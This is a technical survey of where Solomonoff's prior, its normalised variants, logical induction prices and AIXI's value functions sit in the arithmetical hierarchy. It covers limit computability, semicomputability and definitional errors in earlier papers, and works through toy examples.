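Leike and Hutter describe limit computable functions as those with an anytime algorithm, a program that we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer is right (or close to right, if it is a real number) once the program has run for long enough, but we do not know whether it has.

The definition allows a guess to be right at stage 10, wrong at stage 1,000 and right again at stage 1,000,000. If B is uncomputable, any computable rule that always tells us to stop eventually gives the wrong answer for infinitely many x. Examples of such rules are stopping once the guess has stayed the same for a million stages, or for some number of stages computed from x. Combined with g, such a rule is an ordinary program that outputs one answer for each x. If it were wrong for only finitely many x, we could correct those answers with a finite table and so compute B.

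Some sets are too complex for any anytime algorithm. Fin, the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs, is Σ2 but not Δ2, so no anytime algorithm's guesses settle on the right answer for every program. Two nested limits do give the right answer. Let g(e, m, n) be 0 if program e halts within n steps on some input from m to n, and 1 otherwise. As n grows with m fixed, the value settles on 1 if the program never halts on any input from m upwards, and on 0 if it does. As m grows, these settled values settle on 1 exactly when the program is in Fin.

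Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy*, prove that k nested limits yield exactly the Δk+1 sets. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, had shown only that these sets lie in both Σ2k and Π2k. The level is lower than two quantifiers per limit would suggest because we can write each limit as either ∃∀ or ∀∃. With two limits, if we write the outer one as ∃∀ and the inner one as ∀∃, the neighbouring ∀ quantifiers merge and leave ∃∀∃, which is Σ3. Choosing the opposite forms gives Π3.

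With two limits, the latest value no longer reliably indicates the answer. Criscuolo and colleagues point out that no program can turn such a procedure into one sequence of guesses that is eventually right, because then a single limit would have been enough. Leike and Hutter therefore treat limit computability as the highest level of the hierarchy that an ordinary machine can approach.

### Logical induction

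Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Prices change from day to day while a separate program slowly lists the theorems of a theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The prices must not allow any trading strategy computable in polynomial time to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

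To compute the prices for day n, their algorithm first combines a growing number of trading strategies into one, giving each a limited budget. It then searches all finite tables of statements and fractional prices for one at which the combined strategy gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever statements are true. Such a table always exists, so the search ends and each day's prices are computable. The combined strategy's total gain never exceeds $1.

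The price of each statement converges to 1 if the theory proves the statement, to 0 if the theory refutes it, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if it does neither. These limiting probabilities are limit computable by definition, although the prices may keep changing by ever smaller amounts, whereas guesses about whether something belongs to a set must eventually stop changing.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute how long the prices of provable statements take to converge. Suppose a computable function f(φ, ε) gave a day after which the price of φ, if φ is provable, always stays above 1 − ε. We could then find out whether any statement φ is provable by running two searches at once:

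- One looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for numbers b and n such that n is later than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a consistent theory that can describe computations, so f is not computable.

A similar argument shows that the limiting probabilities are not estimable. If a program could approximate them to any desired precision, we could replace the second search with computing better and better approximations until one showed that the limit for φ was below 1.

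Garrabrant and colleagues list computable approximation as the first requirement for a method of this kind. They note that a method Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2013 does not meet it.

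## Classifying real-valued functions such as probabilities and values

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies sets of numbers, but probabilities and expected rewards are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Let f be a real-valued function whose input x is a finite object, such as a string or a history. We can assign f a level either by how well a program can approximate f(x) or by classifying the set of pairs (x, q) for which f(x) is greater than the fraction q. The two methods can disagree when f(x) equals q exactly, and several papers on AIXI mix them.

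### Approximating a function

Suppose a program computes a fraction φ(x, k) for every x and every stage k = 1, 2, 3, ... Then f is

- estimable if φ(x, k) is always less than 1/k away from f(x),
- lower semicomputable if the guesses φ(x, k) never decrease as k grows and converge to f(x),
- upper semicomputable if they never increase and converge to f(x),
- limit computable if they converge to f(x) in any way.

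Each guess for an estimable function has a known margin of error, whereas a guess for a lower semicomputable function is only a lower bound, and f(x) may be far above it.

A function is estimable exactly when it is both lower and upper semicomputable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that if f is estimable, the largest φ(x, j) − 1/j for j ≤ k is a lower bound that never decreases as k grows and converges to f(x). Similarly, the smallest φ(x, j) + 1/j for j ≤ k is an upper bound that never increases and converges to f(x). Conversely, if f is both lower and upper semicomputable, we can compute lower and upper bounds until they are less than 1/k apart, and either bound is then within 1/k of f(x).

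By the real-valued version of the limit lemma, f is limit computable if and only if a machine with a halting oracle can approximate f(x) to any desired precision.

Suppose first that a program's guesses converge to f(x). For each k, the oracle machine can find a stage t such that no two guesses from stage t onward differ by more than 1/(2k), just as it finds a modulus of convergence for a set. Then the guess φ(x, t) is less than 1/k away from f(x).

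For the other direction, suppose the oracle machine can find an interval of length 2/k containing f(x) for every k. By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can guess each interval and eventually settle on the right one. At stage s, we go through the current guesses for k = 1, 2, ..., s in order, stop before the first interval that would leave no point common to all the intervals so far, and output a fraction that lies in every interval we kept. For any K, the guesses for the first K intervals eventually settle. These intervals all contain f(x), so from then on we keep them all and our output is less than 2/K away from f(x).

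### Lower semicomputable measures are estimable

As noted for AIMU, a program can approximate a lower semicomputable probability measure to any precision, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1. The program raises its lower bounds on these probabilities until they add up to more than 1 − ε, at which point each bound is within ε of the true probability.

For example, if the lower bounds for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0.24, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, they add up to 0.99. The probability of 00 is then between 0.24 and 0.25.

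A lower semicomputable semimeasure need not be estimable. One example comes from a source that picks a number e with probability 2^(−e−1), prints e ones and a zero, and then runs program e on its own number, printing another zero if the program halts. The probability of e ones followed by two zeros is 2^(−e−1) if the program halts and 0 if it does not. This probability is lower semicomputable, but approximating it closely enough would solve the halting problem.

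### Turning a function into a set

Leike and Hutter call f Σn-computable if the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q is Σn, and define Πn-computable and Δn-computable in the same way. For n = 1, their Σn-computable functions are the lower semicomputable ones. If the guesses φ(x, k) converge to f(x) from below, then

f(x) > q ⇔ ∃k φ(x, k) > q.

Conversely, if a program lists all pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q, the largest q listed so far for x is a guess from below. (For a probability, we can start with the guess 0.)

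If f is limit computable, its guesses may approach q from above without f(x) being greater than q, so the formula needs a margin 1/m:

f(x) > q ⇔ ∃m ∃t ∀k (k ≥ t → φ(x, k) > q + 1/m).

This is a Σ2 formula, and f(x) < q has a similar one. The table gives the level of both statements for each type of function.

| f is | f(x) > q | f(x) < q |
|---|---|---|
| estimable | Σ1 | Σ1 |
| lower semicomputable | Σ1 | Σ2 |
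| upper semicomputable | Σ2 | Σ1 |
| limit computable | Σ2 | Σ2 |

The converse also holds for the rows on estimable and limit computable functions. For example, if both statements are Σ2, a machine with a halting oracle can list fractions below f(x) and fractions above f(x) until it finds one from each list that are less than 1/k apart. The machine can therefore approximate f(x) to any precision, so f is limit computable.

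### Sums, products and quotients

Solomonoff induction predicts by dividing one probability by another, and an agent's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by a probability. The comments on *the arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, a LessWrong post about an introduction to this subject, give the need to combine Solomonoff induction with such operations as the reason for classifying them.

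If f and g are limit computable, then so are f + g, f − g, f · g and max(f, g), because we can apply the operation to the current guesses at each stage. The same method works for f/g if g is never 0, and for log f if f is always positive.

Division needs more care because it is discontinuous at 0. Leike shows that if the guesses for f(x) and g(x) are both off by less than ε, and ε is smaller than |g(x)|, then the quotient is off by less than

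ε · (|f(x)| + |g(x)|) / (|g(x)| · (|g(x)| − ε)).

With f(x) = 0.3, g(x) = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, this error is about 0.025. With f(x) = 0.01, g(x) = 0.02 and the same ε, the error is 1.5, which makes the guess useless. In both cases the error shrinks to 0 as ε does, so the guesses for the quotient converge.

The same rules hold for estimable functions, but the program must also compute how precise its inputs need to be. For a quotient, it approximates g(x) more and more closely until it can rule out 0, which gives a positive lower bound on |g(x)|.

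Sums and products of nonnegative lower semicomputable functions f and g are lower semicomputable. Differences and quotients may not be, because raising the guess for g(x) lowers f(x) − g(x) and f(x)/g(x). They are still limit computable, provided that g is never 0 for the quotient.

A sum of infinitely many limit computable functions can be one level higher. Any pair of nested limits can be written as such a sum, namely the first inner limit plus the differences between successive inner limits. The sum stays limit computable if a program can compute a bound on the sum of the terms after the m-th, and this bound shrinks to 0 as m grows. A machine with a halting oracle can then approximate the whole sum to any desired accuracy by adding enough terms, each approximated closely enough. Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 have such a bound if the discount weights and their total are estimable,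 since the rewards after step m can add at most the remaining weight.

### Why equality is harder than comparison

Suppose f and g are estimable. To confirm that f(x) > g(y), we can approximate both values more and more closely until the approximation of f(x) exceeds that of g(y) by more than their combined margin of error. This search succeeds exactly when f(x) > g(y), so the statement is Σ1.

No search of this kind can confirm that f(x) = g(y), because two numbers that agree to a million decimal places may still differ in the next one. Equality means that for every k the guesses differ by less than 2/k, which is a Π1 statement.

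For example, let h(e) be 2^(−s) if program e halts on its own number after exactly s steps, and 0 if it never halts. The function h is estimable, because after running the program for k steps we know h(e) to within 2^(−k). But h(e) > 0 exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can decide for every e whether h(e) is positive.

For limit computable functions, comparisons move up one level, so f(x) > g(y) is Σ2, while f(x) = g(y) and f(x) ≤ g(y) are Π2. If we know the two values differ, we can find the larger one in the limit by comparing the current guesses at each stage. If they are equal, which guess is larger may keep changing forever. This is why ties between actions make an optimal policy harder to compute. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can avoid the problem by approximating each value to within ε/2 and choosing the action with the highest approximation.

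### When f(x) equals q

For a program e, let u(e) be the sum of 2^(−n−1) over all inputs n = 0, 1, 2, ... on which e never halts. If e halts on every input, u(e) is 0. If e halts on exactly the even inputs, u(e) is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which is 1/3.

We can compute guesses for u(e) by starting with 1, the sum of 2^(−n−1) over all inputs n, and subtracting the term for n whenever we find that the program halts on input n. The guesses never increase, and they converge to u(e), so u is upper semicomputable and therefore limit computable.

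But u(e) > 0 means that program e runs forever on at least one input. The set of such programs is the complement of the Π2-complete set Tot, so it is Σ2-complete and not Δ2. The set of pairs (e, q) with u(e) > q is therefore not Δ2 either, so u is not Δ2-computable in Leike and Hutter's sense.

The two definitions differ in the case where f(x) equals q. Suppose we try to decide whether f(x) > q by comparing each guess with q. This works in the limit if f(x) is not equal to q, because the guesses eventually stay on the correct side of q. But if f(x) equals q, the guesses may stay above q forever while converging to it, so we answer "yes" at every stage although the right answer is "no". This happens with u(e) and q = 0 if program e halts on every input, because there are always more inputs left to check.

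The problem does not arise for a single real number, because at most one fraction q can equal it, and we can treat that fraction as a special case. *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (2022) describes Zheng and Weihrauch's hierarchy of real numbers, in which a number is computable if and only if it is both Σ1 and Π1. But a function has infinitely many values, and there may be no program that can tell which of them need special treatment.

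The definition by sets is stricter. If the set of pairs with f(x) > q is Δ2, then both f(x) > q and f(x) ≤ q are Σ2. The condition f(x) < q is also Σ2, because it means f(x) ≤ r for some fraction r below q. Since f(x) > q and f(x) < q are both Σ2, f is limit computable by the table's last row. The two definitions differ by at most one level, because f(x) > q is Σ2, and therefore Δ3, for every limit computable f.

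The stricter definition also allows a Δ2-computable function to stop being Δ2-computable when it is subtracted from 1. For example, the function 1 − u is lower semicomputable, so it is Δ2-computable under both definitions. Subtracting it from 1 gives u, which is Δ2-computable only under the definition by approximation.

The same thing happens one level down. A program can decide whether 1 − h(e) > q. The answer is "no" if q ≥ 1, and otherwise it only has to run program e until 2^(−s) is less than 1 − q. But deciding whether h(e) > 0 is the halting problem. Even adding two functions can make the comparison undecidable. Both √2 + h(e) and 2 − √2 are always irrational, so a program can compare each with any fraction, but their sum exceeds 2 exactly when program e halts.

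### Definitions in the literature

In their 2015 paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter define levels by the set f(x) > q but call Δ2-computable functions limit computable because a program's guesses converge to them. Every Δ2-computable function does have such guesses, but so does u, which is not Δ2-computable in this sense. A table in the paper also classifies f(x) < q as Π1 for lower semicomputable f. This is false for f = 1 − u, because 1 − u(e) < 1 means that program e fails to halt on some input, which is Σ2-complete. The entry would be correct for f(x) ≤ q.

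Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the same definition and table. They also give two formulas for the statement M(xy)/M(x) > q, where φ approximates M from below:

∀m ∃k φ(xy, k)/φ(x, m) > q
∃k ∃t ∀m (m ≥ t → φ(xy, k)/φ(x, m) > q).

The two formulas disagree when q is positive, the quotient equals q exactly, and the guesses for M(xy) and M(x) always stay below the true values. The first formula is then true, and the second is correctly false.

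Leike's thesis keeps f(x) > q in the definition but has f(x) ≥ q in the table. This makes the two columns complements of each other, but f(x) ≥ q need not be Σ1 for a lower semicomputable function. For example, 1 − u(e) ≥ 1 means that program e halts on every input. The journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), returns to f(x) > q in both places. In a footnote, Leike and Hutter add that the results also hold for "a slightly different definition", citing a 2016 master's thesis by Manlio Valenti. The proofs of the quotient rule in the thesis and the journal version start from converging guesses, so they fit the definition by approximation.

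In a 2016 Computer Science Stack Exchange question, *what does sigma notation mean in the context of computability of functions*, a reader of the AIXI paper asked where else this definition appeared. One respondent recommended Zheng and Weihrauch's original article, saying that it defines these notions "(correctly)", but did not explain the remark. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, by Leike and Hutter with Cole Wyeth and Jessica Taylor, avoids the problem by defining estimable, lower semicomputable and limit computable functions in terms of programs that approximate them.

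From here on, a function is Δn-computable if a machine with oracle ∅⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ can approximate it to any precision, Σn-computable if such a machine can approximate it from below, and Πn-computable if such a machine can approximate it from above. The Δ1-computable functions are the estimable functions, and the Δ2-computable functions are the limit computable functions. Equivalently, f is Δn-computable exactly when the sets {(x, q) : f(x) > q} and {(x, q) : f(x) < q}, with q rational, are both Σn.

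## Placing Solomonoff's prior and its variants

A program can approximate Solomonoff's prior M from below, which puts M at the lowest uncomputable level, Σ1. Predictions are quotients of values of M and lie higher, at Δ2. Most attempts to turn M into a proper probability measure also lie at Δ2, but some lie higher.

### Adding up programs

M(x) is the chance that the universal machine U prints an output starting with x when its input bits are coin flips. To approximate M(x), we run U on all possible inputs in parallel, giving each more steps at every stage. Whenever U finishes printing x, we take the string p of bits it has read so far and add 2^(−|p|), the chance that the coin flips begin with p. We count each p only once. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x) because the strings we count are the minimal programs for x, so M is lower semicomputable.

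For example, suppose a machine has only four programs:

- 0 prints zeros forever, starting at step 1.
- 10 prints 01 at step 5 and nothing after that.
- 110 prints 00 at step 9 and nothing after that.
- 111 prints 1 and nothing after that.

The machine is not universal, but we can define M for it in the same way. The table shows what we know about M(0) and M(01) at each step and the resulting guess at the probability that a 1 follows a 0.

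| Step | Program found | Bound on M(0) | Bound on M(01) | Guess for M(01)/M(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 110 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 2/7 |

The bounds only rise, but the guess rises when program 10 adds to both the numerator and the denominator, then falls when program 110 adds only to the denominator.

The guesses for M(xy)/M(x) still converge for a universal machine, because both bounds converge and M(x) is never 0. The probability that y follows x is therefore limit computable. However, a later guess can be worse than an earlier one. If the toy machine were slower on program 0, so that we found 110 first, then 10, then 0, the guesses would be 0, 2/3 and 2/7. The second is further from the right answer than the first. Sterkenburg points to this as the difference between limit computability and lower semicomputability, where each new guess is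 at least as accurate as the last.

Long strings make the problem worse. The values of M on all strings of 1,000 bits add up to at most 1, so on average they are at most 2^(−1000). A quotient of two such values is meaningful only if the error in the denominator is far smaller than 2^(−1000).

We can put some limits on a prediction. The bound on M(1) shows that M(0) is at most 1 minus that bound, so the probability of a 1 after a 0 is at least

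(bound on M(01)) / (1 − bound on M(1)).

This lower limit reaches the right answer, 2/7, once all four of the toy machine's programs have printed, but for a universal machine it stays too low forever. This is because some coin flips lead U to print nothing, and we can never rule out that they will eventually produce a 0.

A machine with a halting oracle has no such difficulty, because it can approximate any limit computable function to any precision.

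We can also define M as a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because a program can list them. Given any program that outputs guesses from below, we raise its guess for x to the sum of its guesses for x0 and x1 whenever that sum is larger. We ignore any new guess that would push the empty string's guess above 1. The result is always a semimeasure, and these changes don't affect the limit if the program was already approximating one. To approximate M from below, at stage s we add up the current guesses of the first s programs on the list, each multiplied by a lower bound on its weight. The same method works for environments that respond to actions, so the universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable too.

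### Normalizing M

Solomonoff proposed a normalized version of M that redistributes the missing probability at every step. It gives the empty string probability 1 and, for each bit b, sets

Mnorm(xb) = Mnorm(x) · M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

The ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 0 is the same as under M, but the two probabilities now add up to 1.

In the toy example, M(00) is 5/8 and M(000) is 1/2, because program 110 stops after 00. Normalization gives both strings probability 5/8, since 00 can only continue as 000. No program continues after 01, so the formula divides by 0. This cannot happen with a universal machine, which has, for every x, a program that prints x and then zeros forever.

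Mnorm is limit computable because we can compute each of its values from finitely many values of M, using sums, products and quotients with positive denominators. It is not lower semicomputable. If it were, it would be estimable, because it is a measure, and a program could compute its predictions, which Putnam's argument rules out.

Normalizing M never increases the total loss. Adding a bit b to x multiplies M by M(xb)/M(x) and Mnorm by M(xb)/(M(x0) + M(x1)). The second factor is at least as large as the first because M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x). Mnorm(x) is therefore at least M(x) for every x, so every upper bound on M's total loss also holds for Mnorm.

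Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts Mnorm, a limit computable measure, would not prefer a mixture over all limit computable measures. One answer is that such a mixture is not itself limit computable. For any limit computable predictor, Putnam's construction, carried out with a halting oracle, produces a limit computable sequence on which that predictor fails. Mnorm can be limit computable only because its guarantee covers fewer sequences.

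### Dropping outputs that stop

Instead of redistributing the missing probability step by step, we can leave out every run of U that prints only finitely many symbols. What remains is the measure mixture, which Leike and Hutter take from a 1983 paper by Péter Gács:

M̄(x) = limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n.

A run that prints only k symbols contributes nothing to the sum once x and y together have more than k symbols. So M̄(x) is the probability that U prints an infinite output starting with x.

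For x = 0 in the toy example, the sum is 7/8 for n = 0 and n = 1, and 1/2 from n = 2 onward. Only program 0 prints forever, so M̄(0) is 1/2 and M̄(01) is 0. The probability that a 1 follows a 0 is therefore 0 under M̄, compared with 2/7 under M.

The sums never increase with n, because M is a semimeasure. A machine with a halting oracle can approximate each sum to any precision, so it can approximate M̄(x) from above, which makes M̄ Π2-computable. The machine cannot compute how much further the sums will fall, since they fall whenever another run turns out to have stopped.

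Leike and Hutter give the proof as a formula, writing φ(xy, k) for the k-th lower bound on M(xy):

M̄(x) > q ⇔ ∀n ∃k (the sum of φ(xy, k) over all y of length n is greater than q).

The formula is wrong if the sums stay above q while converging to it, because M̄(x) then equals q. The formulas for quotients have the same problem with equality. This error in the formula doesn't affect the placement, because the argument with approximations from above doesn't use the formula.

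M̄ is not quite a measure. It satisfies M̄(x) = M̄(x0) + M̄(x1) for every x, but its value on the empty string is less than 1. Call this value c. It is the probability that U prints forever, and dividing by it gives the normalized measure mixture

M̄norm(x) = M̄(x)/c.

A machine with the oracle 0″ can approximate both M̄(x) and c to any precision, so it can also approximate their quotient, M̄norm(x). M̄norm is therefore Δ3-computable. The predictions M̄(xy)/M̄(x) are also Δ3-computable, and they are the same for M̄ and M̄norm because c cancels.

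M̄ and M̄norm are in Δ3 rather than Δ2 only because a halting oracle is not enough to compute the number c. If a machine with a halting oracle also had the digits of c, it could lower its upper bounds on M̄ until the bounds for all strings of a given length added up to barely more than c. Each bound would then be close to the true value, so the machine could approximate M̄ and M̄norm to any precision.

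### Choosing a variant

The table gives the level of each variant as a function of one string and as a predictor.

| Variant | Probability of a string | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1 | Δ2 |
| Mnorm | Δ2 | Δ2 |
| M̄ | Π2 | Δ3 |
| M̄norm | Δ3 | Δ3 |

Leike and Hutter also prove that none of these placements can be lowered, though for M̄ and M̄norm they prove it only for specially constructed universal machines. Those two proofs come later, with the general methods for such results.

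For someone who only wants predictions, Mnorm has clear advantages over M. It is at the same level, its probabilities add up to 1, and its total loss is never higher. But unlike M, it cannot be approximated from below. A lower bound on M(x) remains valid however long we keep computing. Many proofs also rely on M belonging to the class of semimeasures that it mixes, and Mnorm is outside that class.

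M also gives the probability that the sequence ends, which is useful only if we take the missing probability literally. Sterkenburg objects that this reading conflicts with a common argument for studying binary sequences, which is that they can encode any prediction problem. If they can, they could also encode the end of the data. He thinks the most natural assumption behind M is that some monotone machine with random input generates the data. Data generated this way may stop, so predicting it is a different problem from predicting a sequence that always continues.

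M̄norm assumes that the data never stop, but computing its predictions requires a stronger oracle, and the guarantee improves only slightly. If M(x) is at least w·μ(x) for some computable measure μ, summing over all continuations of x gives M̄(x) ≥ w·μ(x). Dividing by c, the probability that U prints forever, raises the weight from w to w/c, which lowers the bound on the total extra loss by log₂(1/c) bits. If c is 1/4, for example, the reduction is 2 bits for the whole sequence, however long it is.

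Another option is to mix only computable measures. Solomonoff did this in one of the models in his 1964 paper and noted that the result is not computable. Sterkenburg argues that anyone willing to use an uncomputable predictor may as well choose this mixture, because it gives true probabilities and makes a more natural assumption about the data.

With suitable weights, such a mixture is even limit computable. Consider programs that read a string and output a fraction between 0 and 1, the probability that the next bit is 1. Some of them fail to answer on some strings. We can use a halting oracle to repair them as follows:

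1. For each length n = 0, 1, 2, ..., ask whether the program gives a valid answer on every string of length n.
2. Use its answers as long as it does.
3. From the first length at which it fails, predict 1/2 on every string.

Each repaired predictor is computable, because it is either the original program or a finite table followed by 1/2 forever. If the e-th predictor has weight 2^(−e−1), a machine with a halting oracle can approximate the mixture to any precision by summing enough terms. The mixture is therefore limit computable. Its predictions are too, because one of the programs always outputs 1/2, which keeps every probability positive.

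Some computable measures have irrational conditional probabilities, but for each of them some measure of the repaired kind is at least a fixed positive multiple of it, so the usual loss bound still holds. M̄ is harder to compute because it removes the runs that stop, which requires knowing how much probability they had. Repairing a faulty program doesn't require knowing this, because the program's weight stays in the mixture.

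Reflective oracles provide yet another way to fill in the missing probability, which a later section covers together with agents that use them.

### Why M's predictions are not lower semicomputable

M is lower semicomputable, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate the prediction M(x1)/M(x) from below. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, which Leike and Hutter use in the journal version of their work.

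Let p(b | x) be the predicted probability that bit b follows x, and suppose a program approximates it from below. If p(1 | x) is greater than 1/2, we will eventually find out, but otherwise we may wait forever. Putnam's construction therefore does not work directly, because it requires us to pick an unlikely bit at every step. Instead, we can fill the sequence with ones until we find a place where the approximation shows that p(1 | x) is greater than 1/2, and put a 0 there.

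We approximate p(1 | x) in parallel for the strings x = 1, 11, 111 and so on, until one of the approximations exceeds 1/2. One must, because the all-ones sequence is computable and M's predictions converge on it. We add a 0 to the string we found. Then we search in the same way through the extensions of this new string by more ones, add a 0 to the one we find, and repeat.

The search always succeeds, because any finite string followed by ones forever is a computable sequence. The sequence we construct is therefore computable, but it contains infinitely many zeros, each with a predicted probability below 1/2. So the predictions do not converge on this sequence, which contradicts the fact that M's predictions converge on every computable sequence.

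The proof uses only this convergence property of M, so it shows that no lower semicomputable predictor converges to correct predictions on every computable sequence, whether or not the predictor comes from a universal machine.

M's predictions are not upper semicomputable either. Since M assigns the empty string the value 1, the predicted probability of x after the empty string is M(x). If a program could approximate M(x) from above as well as from below, M would be estimable, which it is not.

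The original proof was longer, but it also shows a pattern that M fails to learn. It uses an earlier result that, for some sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, M's probability for the repeated bits does not converge to 1. The other bits follow no computable pattern. Leike and Hutter construct a semimeasure ν that copies M's predictions for these other bits and gives probability 1 to each repetition.

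If M's predictions were lower semicomputable, ν would be too, so M(x) would be at least some positive constant times ν(x). But the ratio M(x)/ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that M assigns to the repeated bits. Infinitely many of these probabilities are below a fixed number less than 1, so the product shrinks to 0, which contradicts the lower bound.

M therefore learns every pattern that determines the whole sequence, but it can fail on a simple rule that determines only half of it.

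### Defining a predictor by its conditional probabilities

This theorem bears on whether M is a universal predictor. Levin obtained a class with a universal element, M, by enlarging the class of computable measures to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, notes that others have made the same move elsewhere. In 1966, for example, Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes a universal test, which exists because he allowed all tests of the corresponding Σ1 kind.

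If the enlarged class contained every possible method of prediction, M would itself be a possible method and would do as well as any other, up to a constant amount of loss. This is a weaker claim than that M can learn every pattern in nature, because it requires only that M do well whenever some method does.

Sterkenburg argues that this claim fails because a prediction method takes the data so far and outputs a probability for what comes next. We should therefore identify the method with its conditional probabilities, and ask whether those are computable, lower semicomputable or limit computable. For estimable measures that give every string a positive probability, it makes no difference whether we classify the conditional probabilities or the probabilities of strings, because we can get the former from the latter by division and the latter from the former by multiplication.

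Only the multiplication preserves lower semicomputability. If a program can approximate all the conditional probabilities from below, it can also approximate their product from below. But M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure with conditional probabilities that are not lower semicomputable. If we define the possible methods as those with lower semicomputable conditional probabilities, M's predictor is not among them.

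The wider class of limit computable methods includes M's predictor, but the predictor is no longer universal for that class. Putnam's construction, given a halting oracle, yields a limit computable sequence on which M's predictor fails and which another limit computable method predicts perfectly. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal arguments, given stronger oracles, rule out a universal method at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

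M's predictor is universal only among predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures. Sterkenburg considers this class an unnatural definition of a prediction method, since lower semicomputability is required of the probabilities of whole strings and not of the predictions themselves. The objection does not affect M's guarantee on data from a computable measure.

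## Placing AIXI and related agents

An agent that predicts with the universal mixture ξ inherits the difficulties of M, and it must also add up rewards over an unlimited future and find the action with the largest total. A proof that places such an agent in the arithmetical hierarchy therefore classifies the environment first, then the value function, then the policy. For AIXI, their levels are Σ1, Δ2 and Δ3. Under Hutter's original definition for an unlimited future, they are Σ1, Π2 and Δ4.

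### The environment

AINU's environment ν and AIXI's mixture ξ are lower semicomputable, and AIMU's environment μ is estimable. AIXI is a special case of AINU, so every upper bound for AINU also holds for AIXI.

For AINU and AIXI, the probability of the next percept is in general only limit computable, like M's predictions. Leike and Hutter consider a different definition, in which an environment is a lower semicomputable map from histories to next-percept probabilities. The mixture over all such environments is not a map of this kind, so AIXI would no longer be a special case of AINU. An environment could also be defined by the conditional probabilities of an ordinary semimeasure over actions and percepts together. Every environment can be represented this way, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the correspondence does not seem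 to hold among lower semicomputable functions.

### The recursive value

Leike and Hutter call the value that defines AIXI recursive, because the value after the next step appears in the formula for the value now. To classify it, we postpone the division. Let ν(h) be the probability of the percepts in h given its actions, and let h end just before step t. For a cutoff m, define

Nₘ(h, a) = Σₑ [γₜ · r(e) · ν(hae) + maxₐ′ Nₘ(hae, a′)]

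for t ≤ m, and let Nₘ be 0 after step m. The value of action a is the limit of Nₘ(h, a) as m grows, divided by Γₜ · ν(h). Here Γₜ is the total discount weight from step t on, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1.

For each m, we get Nₘ from nonnegative lower semicomputable functions by finitely many sums, products and maxima, so Nₘ is lower semicomputable if the discount function is. Raising m only adds rewards, and no reward is negative, so Nₘ never falls. A program can therefore approximate the limit from below by raising m and the precision together. The denominator Γₜ · ν(h) is lower semicomputable as well. The value is a quotient of two lower semicomputable functions, which makes it limit computable. (If ν(h) is 0, the quotient is undefined, but the agent never meets such a history, and a halting oracle can recognize it.)

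Assuming nonnegative rewards keeps this proof short, but allowing bounded negative rewards would not raise the level. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the rewards after step m change the value by at most Γₘ₊₁/Γₜ. This bound goes to 0 as m grows, so the infinite sum is still limit computable, as it is for rewards between 0 and 1.

### The iterative value

Hutter's original definition extends expectimax, the standard search method for games with chance moves. It fixes a lifetime m, adds up the rewards in each history that reaches step m, averages over these histories, and then lets m grow. Leike and Hutter call the result the iterative value. (Their journal version writes V for the recursive value and W for the iterative one, while their 2015 paper on AIXI has the letters the other way round.)

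The two values agree when the environment is a measure. They differ when it can end, because the iterative value counts only histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions:

- α pays a reward of 1, and then the world ends.
- β pays a small reward ε, and the world continues forever without further rewards.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the first step has discount weight 1/2. Under the recursive value, α is worth 0.5 and β is worth 0.005. The iterative value gives the same numbers for m = 1. For m ≥ 2, no history that starts with α reaches step m, so α is worth 0 and β is still worth 0.005. Iterative AINU therefore picks β and receives a hundredth of the reward it would have received from α. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, an agent of this kind does not maximize expected reward.

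The iterative value drops histories that end and does not rescale the probabilities of the rest, so an action that halves the chance of survival also halves the value of everything that follows. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever, but strictly speaking, conditioning would rescale those probabilities.

An iterative agent can also abandon its plan. Suppose the lifetime is 3, all three steps have equal weight, and the first step gives a reward of 1. At step 2, a safe action gives 0.2, and a risky one gives 1 but ends the world half the time. Step 3 gives nothing. Counted from step 1, the safe action is worth 1.2 and the risky one is worth half of 2, or 1. Counted from step 2, they are worth 0.2 and 0.5. The agent therefore plans at step 1 to take the safe action but takes the risky one at step 2, because the reward from step 1 no longer counts. "Iterative AIXI"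 therefore has to mean the agent that, after every history, takes the first action of the plan that looks best at that point.

The α/β example also shows why the iterative value is harder to compute. The value of α drops from 0.5 to 0 when m goes from 1 to 2, and in another environment the drop might come at m = 1,000,000. A late ending cancels rewards from the first steps, so the remaining discount weight does not limit how far the value can still fall.

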